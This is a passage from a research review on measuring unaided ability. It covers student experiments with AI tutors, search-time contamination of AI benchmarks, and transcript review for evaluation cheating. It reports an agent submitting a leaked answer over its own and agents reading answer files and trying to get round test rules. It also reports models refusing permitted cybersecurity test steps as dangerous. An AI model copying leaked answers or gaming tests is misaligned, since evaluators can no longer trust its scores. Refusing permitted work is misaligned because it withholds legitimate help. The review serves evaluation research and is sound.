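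These results are only mildly reassuring. Participants received the same payment whatever they scored, so they had much less reason to cheat than a pupil who needs a C. The experiment also had only about 75 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, the average Steger and colleagues had found.

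## Experiments on people working with and without AI help

Experiments can isolate the effect of help in a way that comparing coursework and exam marks cannot, because researchers randomly choose who gets help and then give everyone the same test. Recent experiments with AI chatbots found that people often do better work while they have the AI, but that this work can be a poor guide to what they can do alone. Researchers are also finding it harder to keep a comparison group unaided.

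### Practising mathematics with GPT-4

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. An earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the method in detail. In autumn 2023, about 50 classes each had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on their own, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' grades.

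Only the practice differed between classes. Some classes had just their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4, which was instructed to help the pupil solve the problem. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solution and a teacher-supplied list of common mistakes. It was instructed to give hints and never the full answer.

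| Condition | Practice score | Compared with textbooks | Exam score | Compared with textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | | 32.1% | |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 48% higher | 26.7% | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 127% higher | 31.7% | No significant difference |

The scores for the two GPT conditions are the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect, adjusted for pupils' earlier grades. In the terms of Salomon and colleagues, the practice score shows an effect "with" the technology and the exam score an effect "of" it. GPT Base raised practice scores but lowered exam scores, so a teacher who saw only the practice marks would have thought these classes were well ahead.

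Bastani and colleagues thought the lower exam scores were more likely to have come from pupils copying GPT Base's answers than from pupils learning faulty methods from it. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" Its arithmetic errors lowered practice marks about as much as its reasoning errors did, although pupils who were following the working should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time, but they found no sign that its reasoning errors carried over to the matching exam questions.

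Pupils with GPT Tutor had to do more of the thinking. They sent more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly tried problems themselves or asked for help with a step. This probably explains why they did not do worse than the textbook group in the exam. But they did no better either, even though their practice score had been more than twice as high.

Asking pupils how they had done would not have shown that their practice marks were misleading. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. Both versions also narrowed the differences between pupils during practice, but the differences returned in the exam, so the practice scores understated how much pupils varied in what they could do alone.

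Exam scores fell by 5.4 percentage points with GPT Base, with a margin of error from about one point to ten. Pupils sat the exam straight after practising, so the experiment provides little evidence about lasting effects. It also involved only one school, and newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. With a newer model, GPT Base would give pupils more reliable answers to copy, which might not help them learn.

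### How people use the help

Using AI can sometimes improve how people later perform without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, studied 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use AI. In a test immediately afterwards, without AI, those students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

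The essays written while the AI was available were a poor guide to this learning. Students who could use it wrote only slightly better essays than those who couldn't, and the difference could have been due to chance. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the same students did better than the others on style and relevance to the question.

Chat records showed that 49% of those who used the AI worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, while 32% had it do the work. Students who had the AI do the work wrote first essays that were 0.54 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but a week later the difference was only 0.02. For the students who had asked for explanations, the difference was 0.05 at first and 0.22 later, though the later figure is imprecise. Students chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may also have differed in motivation or ability.

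*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division in one of three experiments with 1,222 people in total. Adults recruited online worked on fractions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then everyone did three more problems without it. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the group that never had AI. The 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly used it to get answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Nobody's payment depended on their score, so people may have tried less hard than they would in an exam.

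In an earlier version of this experiment the gap was much larger, 57% against 74%, but access to AI had affected who was excluded. Liu and colleagues wanted to exclude people who could not do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People with GPT-5 could pass this check by asking it for the answers. After all exclusions, the AI group had lost six of its 191 members and the comparison group 43 of its 163. The comparison group had probably lost many of its weakest members, while the AI group had kept its own. The later experiment avoided this by first testing everyone without AI.

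Aided scores can even rank people in the wrong order. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game scored by the number of discs they held at the end, out of 64. People with AI averaged 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without it, but the AI group had no reliable advantage in later rounds without AI. Among 97 people who had used AI, the correlation between aided and unaided scores was −0.31, so those who scored higher with AI tended to score slightly lower without it. If the AI had added the same number of discs to everyone's score, the correlation would have been positive.

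*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) reports a related result from a programming course, though without random assignment. An AI examiner questioned students in writing about specific lines of the code they had submitted. Their scores on these questions had almost no correlation with the quality of the code (−0.07), but a moderate one with their average grades (0.42). Help from AI could explain the lack of correlation with code quality, but so could a difference between writing code well and explaining it.

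Contractor and Reyes compared their results with those of 13 other randomised experiments on AI and learning. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, but individual results ranged from clear losses to larger gains. Losses often occurred when the AI could do the practice for the learner. An examiner therefore cannot estimate unaided skill by subtracting a standard amount from an aided score, because the right amount depends on the tool and how each person used it.

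### AI answers in a university's exams

In these experiments, the researchers knew who had access to AI. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, tested whether markers would notice AI-written answers without being told about them. In summer 2023 the team created accounts for 33 fictitious psychology students at the University of Reading and submitted 63 sets of answers written by GPT-4. The exams were online and unsupervised. Some asked for four short answers in two and a half hours, and others for a 1,500-word essay within eight hours.

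The researchers pasted each question into GPT-4 with a standard instruction, removed any reference list, and submitted the text almost unchanged. The markers had guidance on spotting misconduct, and nearly all knew that students might use AI. They still flagged only four of the 63 submissions, so 94% went undetected. They mentioned AI in two of the four cases.

The AI's grades averaged just over five percentage points higher than those of the 1,134 real submissions, or about half a degree class. In four of the five modules, the AI's median grade almost always beat that of a random sample of real students. In the only final-year module, it did so just 19% of the time, but the researchers had submitted only three essays for it.

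These figures describe GPT-4 in 2023 and a university that had not yet adapted to it. The closest later test of detection is *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025), in which graders marked AI answers without knowing about the experiment. One grader was suspicious while marking. The others said they could not tell the AI's answers from students' work, even after the researchers revealed which were which. In *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (2025), markers graded AI answers to eight first-year exams alongside students' scripts, but the researchers disguised the AI answers because they were studying only the grades.

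Studies of other kinds of writing also found that people are poor at detecting AI. *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Deans and colleagues in which experts reading graduate coursework in their own fields did only marginally better than chance. In *Confidence without consensus*, reviewers could not reliably distinguish AI-written summaries of urology research from human ones, and their confidence did not indicate whether they were right. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* found human judgement no better than chance. Detection software could distinguish heavier from lighter use of AI, but some tools did this better than others.

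A marker who sees only the finished answer has little chance of confirming who wrote it. The marker also needs some evidence of how the candidate produced the work, such as supervision or a record of the process.

### Developers who did not want to work without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR experiment in which 16 software developers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each developer listed the tasks in advance, and most of the tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers reported how long they took and usually recorded their screens, which gave METR a record of the process.

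Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. They knew their projects very well and used the tools of early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to other programmers and does not measure the effect of today's AI. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened is a stronger reason not to rely on people's own estimates of how much help they received.

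In the condition without AI, developers could still use search engines, some of which use AI to produce their results. As with "unaided" work in a GCSE, the meaning of "without AI" depended on what help was permitted.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. By February 2026 it had decided the results were unreliable. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because the experiment was missing the people and tasks that AI helped most.

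More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do unaided. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it, because "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

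A developer's choice of which tasks to submit can greatly change an experiment's result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and the other five to nine hours each. The total falls from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the second five tasks, the measured saving will be 10%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because the developer left out the other tasks before any were assigned.

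Other problems arose after tasks had been randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. Some could not say how long a task had taken with AI because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Others said the quality of the finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI.

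METR is considering several changes to the design, each with drawbacks. It could assign each developer to work either with or without AI throughout. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. METR could also set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from choosing them but would lose the real work that made the first experiment unusual. More people might follow the rules if the experiment were shorter and paid more.

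Questionnaires don't need an unaided group, but they depend on people's estimates. METR (2026) surveyed people in May about how much AI had increased the value of their work. On average, respondents estimated that the value in March 2026 was twice what it would have been without AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers had been in 2025.

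### When the comparison group secretly uses AI

People in the no-AI group may also agree to the rules and then break them. Suppose the average score without AI is m, and AI adds b marks to anyone who uses it. If everyone in the AI group uses it, and so does a share q of the other group, the averages are:

AI group = m + b

"No-AI" group = (1 − q)m + q(m + b) = m + qb

measured effect = (m + b) − (m + qb) = (1 − q)b

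If AI adds ten marks and a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses it, the measured effect will be eight marks. If half the group uses it, the measured effect will be five. Recruiting more people makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

Researchers can correct the result if they know q, the share of no-AI tasks on which people used AI anyway. Becker and colleagues checked screen recordings of 54 such tasks and found that developers had used AI in three, at least once apparently by accident. At that rate, about 6%, the true slowdown would be about 20% instead of 19%. With so few recordings, the real rate could have been as high as 15%, but even then the true slowdown would be only about 23%. The recordings are therefore good evidence that cheating did not distort the result much.

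The formula assumes that people who secretly use AI gain as much from it as everyone else. But the people most tempted to use it may be those who need it most. Suppose AI adds 25 marks for a fifth of people and 6.25 for the rest, which is still ten on average. If everyone in the comparison group who would gain 25 marks cheats, the group's average rises by five marks, and the measured effect is five instead of eight. Researchers would then need to know who cheated as well as how many did.

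The measured effect is similarly diluted when some people in the AI group choose not to use AI. At Middlebury, permission to use AI increased the share of students who did so by about 67 percentage points. Dividing the 6.7-point gain in test scores by 0.67 gives ten points, which is Contractor and Reyes's estimate for the students who used AI because they were allowed to. The smaller figure is more useful to a college deciding whether to permit AI, since it cannot make students use it, while the larger one is more relevant to somebody deciding whether to use AI.

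The grades at Reading may also contain this kind of error. Scarfe and colleagues could not tell how many of the real students had used AI, but suspected that many had. If 30% of them had submitted AI answers that earned the same grades as the fictitious students' answers, an apparent AI advantage of five points would mean a true advantage of about seven points over unaided students.

Cheating can also make an effect look too large, if people in the AI group keep using AI in a test meant to be unaided. At Middlebury, students who had been allowed AI while learning were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules in the first such test. Contractor and Reyes calculated that this could explain up to about a third of the gain in that test.

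To detect cheating, the researchers had two supervisors watch each room and later asked students about their own behaviour. In the group without AI, the supervisors reported 2.9% of students for cheating in the test, and 2.0% admitted it. The combined figure was 4.9%, so the supervisors had reported none of the students who admitted cheating.

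## Experiments that remove search and sources from AI systems

Researchers can measure what search adds to an AI model's score by running it on the same questions with and without search. Recent experiments of this kind found that agents sometimes copy answers from test material on the web. On most of the benchmarks studied, copying explained only a small part of the gain from search. Questions that the models could already answer without search were often a bigger problem.

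### Memory, search and copied answers

A search agent can get a benchmark question right by knowing the answer from its training, by working it out from information it finds on the web, or by finding a copy of the test with the answer attached. Testers usually want the agent to work the answer out from what it finds.

The third case is search-time contamination, which Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) define in *Search-Time Data Contamination* as finding clues to the answer in material "derived from the evaluation set itself". Turning off search removes this contamination but not training contamination, where the model saw the test during training and may have memorised the answers. Han and colleagues' definition is narrower than CAISI's, which covers any information that the testers did not intend the agent to have.

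Testers can change what an agent has access to in several ways, and each removes something different.

| Change to the test | What it removes | What can still raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off search | Useful pages and copied answers | Memory, including memorised test answers |
| Block one website | Copies on that site, along with its useful pages | Memory, search and copies elsewhere |
| Allow only pages older than the benchmark | Later copies, along with useful later pages | Memory, older pages and copies that the filter misses |
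| Use one fixed collection of documents | Copies outside the collection and differences between search engines | Memory and search within the collection |
| Take the supporting documents out of that collection | The evidence for the right answer | Memory |
| Ask about very recent facts | Most memory | Search and any copies already online |

### Copies of the test on one website

Many benchmarks are available on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models. One of them is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts in more than 100 subjects. Its makers restricted access to it, but other users had uploaded open copies with the answers. Some had also removed the "canary string", a marker that helps AI developers keep a test out of their training data.

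In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues tested three search agents made by Perplexity on HLE, SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and GPQA (448 graduate-level science questions). The agents attempted each GPQA question four times. The researchers logged every source and counted an attempt as contaminated if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face address containing the benchmark's name.

| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
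|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

In one transcript, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer to an HLE question, compared it with the answer in an uploaded copy, and submitted the copy's answer instead.

On HLE, accuracy was over 10 percentage points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest for Sonar Pro, and 20 points higher for Sonar Deep Research. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by "approximately 15%". They probably mean percentage points, since they were measuring a difference in accuracy, but they do not state the unit. They also give a single figure instead of one for each agent and benchmark. A later workshop abstract of *Search-Time Data Contamination* reports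 the drop but not its size.

If the drop was 15 points on HLE, its effect on Sonar Pro's overall score is easy to work out:

effect on the overall score = share of questions contaminated × drop on those questions

= 3.36% × 15 points = 0.5 points

That is about 13 questions out of 2,500. If the researchers meant 15% of the original accuracy, the effect would be even smaller. But half a point can matter when models' scores are close. Han and colleagues note that only 2.2 points separated OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on HLE.

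Search as a whole made a much larger difference. The researchers ran each benchmark under five conditions:

- open search, with the agents' normal settings
- no search
- search with Hugging Face blocked
- search of Hugging Face only
- search limited to pages from before the benchmark's release

Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on HLE with open search as without it, and more than twice as high on SimpleQA. Even if its HLE score with search had been only 15%, search would have added ten points, or 20 times the estimated effect of the copies. Blocking Hugging Face lowered overall scores on both benchmarks modestly.

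The count of contaminated questions is rough because it misses copies on other websites and copies whose addresses do not contain the benchmark's name. It may also include questions for which the retrieved page did not show the agent the answer. The rates also apply only to Perplexity's agents, because agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Han and colleagues suspected that those agents' search tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

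### Why GPQA was different

GPQA scores barely changed in any of the five conditions. GPQA's designers had tried to write questions that people could not answer by searching the web, and Han and colleagues concluded that the models could solve most of them without search.

Agents that retrieved a copy of GPQA also did no better on those questions than on the others, and sometimes did slightly worse. But the copies may still have helped, because Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on the affected questions fell when the researchers blocked Hugging Face. The scores may be no higher because agents search more when a question is hard, which gives them more chances to come across a copy. Suppose an agent would get 55% of these harder questions right without a copy and 70% with one, while it gets 75% of the easier ones right. The copies would add 15 points, but the agent would still score lower on the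 contaminated questions.

A score that stays the same without search may also include memorised answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have been through only the first and longest stage of training. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, and let it continue writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of this text was in their instructions. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 34.6% of GPQA's main set, while the other three models reproduced none of it.

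The researchers then recalculated the models' scores on 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first place among the four models to last, while two of the others lost only 1.3 and 1.5 points. This adjustment is severe, since a model might have solved some of the questions anyway, but it shows that models can still gain marks by copying when they take a test without search. Supervised GCSE French assessments had the same weakness, because pupils could write out an essay they had learned by heart.

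### Pages from before the benchmark

Han and colleagues limited search by date, aiming to exclude every page that copied or discussed a benchmark after its release. With this limit, agents scored lower on HLE and SimpleQA than with open search, but still much higher than without search. So much of the benefit of search came from older pages, and some came from later ones. Some of the later pages may have been copies of the benchmark on sites other than Hugging Face, and others may have been new articles about the subject of the question.

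The size of this effect is uncertain because date filters are unreliable. Perplexity's filter uses the dates recorded for each page, and some pages have none. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo. They took 393 questions with known outcomes from a forecasting website and used the filters to search for pages from before each question opened. At least one page revealed the outcome for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

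Some of these pages had an old publication date but newer content. In one case, the filter let through a 2016 article for a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. A list of related stories beside the article mentioned a launch in December 2023.

El Lahib and colleagues also measured how much such pages helped a model to forecast. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions, the model scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with pages that contained no later information, and 0.108 with pages that revealed or strongly hinted at the outcome. Almost all of the apparent benefit of search therefore came from information that a real forecaster could not have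 had.

Stricter filtering leaves fewer leaks. An audit of *OracleProto* (2026), another forecasting benchmark, found later facts in 137 of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter. But an agent may read many results for one question. If the leaks were spread at random, an agent that read 50 results would have about an even chance of seeing at least one leak.

### Finding the question without the answer

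An agent may also find a test question without its answer. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) describes a web search for the questions from a 2023 exam for doctors. Of the 194 pages it returned, 169 contained the question but only 36 contained the correct answer. Many of the others belonged to paid revision sites that showed the question and hid the answer.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore divided leaks into three types:

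- Benchmark metadata leakage means that the search results include an address associated with a benchmark or an exam site. The agent may never open the page.
- Question-context leakage means that the agent retrieves the wording of the question, or the passage on which it was based, but not the answer.
- Explicit answer leakage means that the agent retrieves both the question and its answer.

The researchers detected the first type by matching web addresses against a list, and the second by looking for long stretches of the question's wording. For the third, they used another AI model to read the pages. They checked its results by hand on 160 questions from one benchmark and found that it had caught 83% of the leaked answers, with no false positives.

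The main experiment used six medical benchmarks to test Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba that lets researchers see all its searches. Two of the benchmarks, HLE-149 and MMLU, are selections from larger tests. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's breakdown of scores by type of leak.

| Benchmark | Questions | Score without search | Score with search | Questions with leaked answers | Score with search on the other questions |
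|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 89.0% | 91.3% | 34 (2.7%) | 91.1% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 72.5% | 87.3% | 507 (24.3%) | 84.7% |
| MMLU | 544 | 92.0% | 94.9% | 42 (7.7%) | 94.4% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 28.4% | 40.6% | 23 (0.9%) | 40.3% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 15.4% | 24.8% | 3 (2.0%) | 23.3% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 73.2% | 76.2% | 9 (3.0%) | 75.8% |

MedMCQA had by far the most leaked answers, because its questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, which many revision sites reproduce. When the agent found the answer to a MedMCQA question, it usually used it, and it got about 95% of these questions right. It got 62% right when it found only the question, compared with 84% when it had seen only a suspicious web address.

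Wang and colleagues also tracked the agent's provisional answer at each step. On MedMCQA, 19% of these answers were correct when the agent found a leaked answer, and 79% were correct one step later. These figures overstate the improvement, because the agent was marked wrong if it had not yet given an answer. Some websites listed the multiple-choice options in a different order, so the agent occasionally needed another step or two to match the leaked answer to the right option.

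### Were the leaked questions equally hard?

Wang and colleagues reported that search-time contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. The figure appears to come from HLE-149, where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on the 77 questions without any leak. The difference measures inflation only if the questions with and without leaks were equally hard, as the researchers assumed.

Their own data give reasons to doubt this. The agent found leaked answers to only three HLE questions. If it would have got all three wrong without them, its overall score would have been two points lower, not four. The detector may have missed a leak or two, but the agent got 16 of the 77 questions right and 21 of the other 72, and a difference of that size could easily occur by chance if the leaks had no effect.

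On MedMCQA, the agent scored 90.2% on questions without a leak and 87.3% overall, so the same calculation would suggest, absurdly, that contamination lowered its score by about three points. Questions with and without a leak probably differ because an agent that struggles with a question searches for longer and sees more addresses. The list of suspicious addresses was also broad, including any that contained the words "quiz", "question" or "test", which will come up more often in some subjects than in others.

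Leaving out only the questions with leaked answers gives a more plausible estimate, in which leaks added about two and a half points on MedMCQA, one and a half on HLE-149 and less than half a point on each of the others. Most of the gain from search remains. On MedXpertQA, for example, search still raises the score from 28.4% to 40.3%. This estimate also assumes that the excluded questions were typical, though it excludes fewer of them. Rerunning the same questions with the leaks blocked, as Han and colleagues did, avoids that assumption.

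A high rate of leaks can also have little effect on the score. Wang and colleagues gave the first 100 MedQA questions to Google's Gemini Deep Research, which visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could add at most three points. The 60% rate is much higher than Han and colleagues found in 2025, when Google's agent almost never retrieved copies of the tests they used, although they looked only at Hugging Face.

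Leaks also depend on what an agent can search. Valyu, an agent that searches selected professional sources instead of the open web, found no leaked answers to the 100 MedQA questions. It found leaked answers to at least 65 of 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark based on summaries of medical research in the PubMed database. Valyu can search PubMed, so it could find the article behind the question. Whether that counts as contamination depends on the purpose of the test, since a doctor with a research question would look for the same article.

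### One collection for every agent

Even when websites are blocked and dates are filtered, agents still search a web that changes from day to day. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Its questions come from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A typical question gives several vague clues about a person, event or publication and asks for the name.

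To build the collection, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. Student annotators then checked the pages and looked for more where necessary, which took over 400 hours. They confirmed the evidence for 830 questions. The researchers also added misleading documents, which they found by splitting each question into about seven simpler searches. On average, a question had about six supporting documents and 76 misleading ones.

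Each model then answered the questions with no search tool, with keyword search, and with a newer tool that matches documents by meaning. The figures come from the version Chen and colleagues published in 2026.

| Model | No search | Keyword search | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
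| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% |

The search tool changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Claude Opus 4 with keyword search, but Opus did better with the other tool. On the open web, each company's agent may use its own search engine, so testers could mistake a difference between search engines for a difference between models.

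The first column shows how much the models could answer from memory. GPT-5 and o3 did so much better than the others that Chen and colleagues suspected OpenAI had trained them on BrowseComp. Search raised GPT-5's score by 44 points, from 26 to 70. The two scores don't show how many of the 70 points came from memory, because with search GPT-5 might have found many of the answers it could already give without it.

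The fixed collection also let the researchers test finding evidence separately from using it. Given all the supporting documents for each question, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% correctly, compared with 35.4% when it had to search for them. Most of its errors therefore came from failing to find the evidence. Part of the problem was that the search tool showed only the beginning of each document. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its score rose to 43.6%.

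A fixed collection gives a fairer comparison than the live web but a less realistic one. It contains no interactive pages or video, for example, and it may favour pages that o3 finds easily. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google, ten points lower than with the better of the two tools on the fixed collection.

### Search without the evidence

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) used the BrowseComp-Plus collection to find out whether agents were discovering answers or just checking their own guesses. The researchers tested six newer models without search, then with a search tool after removing every supporting document from the collection but leaving the misleading ones. They gave each model four attempts per question and counted the question as correct if any attempt succeeded, so these scores are more generous than those of Chen and colleagues.

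All six models did worse with a search tool that could not find the evidence than with no search tool. Their average fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with the tool. MiniMax M2.5 fell the most, from 44.5% to 8.0%.

The researchers concluded that the agents used search mainly to confirm what they already believed. In a separate analysis of transcripts with the supporting documents restored, the key information in over half of the search queries had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a document. After retrieving supporting evidence, the four models with reported figures used it less than a third of the time.

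Scores may also have fallen because agents reasonably dropped correct guesses when they found no evidence for them, as a careful human researcher might. The misleading documents, chosen because they resembled the real evidence, probably also drew agents towards wrong answers. The result therefore shows that the models already knew many of the answers, but it is weaker evidence that they search badly.

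### Questions about the past 90 days

To make memory less useful, the same team wrote 335 new questions that each depend on something published in the 90 days before they built the benchmark. They took the facts from regularly updated databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes. They left out widely reported events, which a model might have learned about in a late stage of training, and facts that could soon change, such as a film's total earnings. One question starts from a software flaw disclosed in 2026 and asks when a similar flaw had appeared in an email marketing tool.

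Three people tried to answer each LiveBrowseComp question using web search, and the researchers dropped the question if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. They also dropped questions that people could answer entirely from older pages. Another group of people then solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions, which suggests that the new questions were no harder for a person with a search engine.

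Without search, all 11 models tested scored below 2% on the new questions in LiveBrowseComp. With search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The drop between the two benchmarks ranged from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0. DeepSeek v3.2 ranked last on BrowseComp but sixth on LiveBrowseComp.

The researchers attributed the falls in scores to the loss of memorised knowledge. Memory probably explains part of the falls, but it does not predict their size very well. MiniMax M2.5 had answered about twice as many BrowseComp questions from memory as GLM 5.1 (44.5% against 23.3%), yet its score fell slightly less, by 32.4 points against 34.1. New and obscure facts may also be harder for an agent's search tool to find, even if people manage about as well as before. Models that did well on one benchmark still tended to do well on the other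 (rank correlation 0.74).

Later models may learn the facts behind recent questions in training. The LiveBrowseComp questions are also on Hugging Face, where an agent could find them. *LiveNewsBench* keeps its questions current by automatically generating new ones from recent news articles, and people check a sample.

In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to keep copied answers out while leaving the rest of the web open. They blocked pages on Hugging Face and the software-sharing site GitHub that were known to hold benchmarks, as well as any address containing a benchmark's name, and applied the same rules to the agent's search queries and results. Before adding these rules, they had found agents reading answer files and records of how earlier agents had solved the same questions. With the rules in place, their own small agent scored 61.6% on BrowseComp and 31.3% on LiveBrowseComp.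 Because a 30-point gap remained with the known copies blocked, copying from those sites is unlikely to be the main reason that agents do better on BrowseComp's older questions.

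## What records of AI test runs show

Running a benchmark with search blocked shows how much outside help adds to a model's average score, but not which answers depended on it. To identify those answers, evaluators read transcripts, which record an agent's messages, tool calls and results in order. Reviews published since late 2025 have found that agents often try to get round the rules of a test, and that most of these attempts gain them nothing. But in one case a model broke the rules so often that its testers could not tell how capable it was.

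### How evaluators review transcripts

Unlike a finished essay, a transcript shows most of what an agent did during a test, including the pages it opened and the code it ran, so an evaluator can often see where an answer came from. But there can be a lot to read. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, analysed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Many were equivalent to dozens of pages of text.

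People can therefore read only a sample. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, recommends reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others. It also suggests picking out runs that look odd. An agent may have found a shortcut if it succeeds in very few steps, or if it solves hard tasks but fails easier ones.

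A random sample is a poor way to find rare events. If agents cheat successfully in 0.3% of runs, a sample of 100 transcripts will contain no such run about 74% of the time. An evaluator would have to read about 770 transcripts to have a 90% chance of finding at least one.

Keyword searches cover every transcript but miss anything worded unexpectedly. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, models scored surprisingly low on a cybersecurity test. In some low-scoring transcripts, the agent declined to carry out key steps, often describing them as too dangerous. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few of these refusals but missed others that contained none of the words. A refusal lowers the score even if the model has the ability, so reviewing transcripts can reveal that a score is too low as well as too high.

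Some evaluators now have other AI models read every transcript and pass the suspicious ones to people. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system with three AI reviewers. Each receives the transcript, the score, information about the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and lists the relevant messages so a person can find them quickly. CAISI averages the three ratings and reports cases with an average of at least 5. A run rated 8, 4 and 2 would average 4.7 and would not be reported, even though one reviewer was fairly sure.

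CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, because people could check the flagged runs and refine the list but would not have noticed a kind of cheating that the reviewers missed entirely. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the reviewers sometimes mistook legitimate solutions for cheating and became much more reliable once they could see the intended solution.

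Even after a reviewer has flagged a run, a long one may be hard for a person to follow. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool that turns a transcript into an account of the agent's activities, with links to the original passages. AI models do some of the labelling, but users supply the categories and definitions.

### Why the counts are lower bounds

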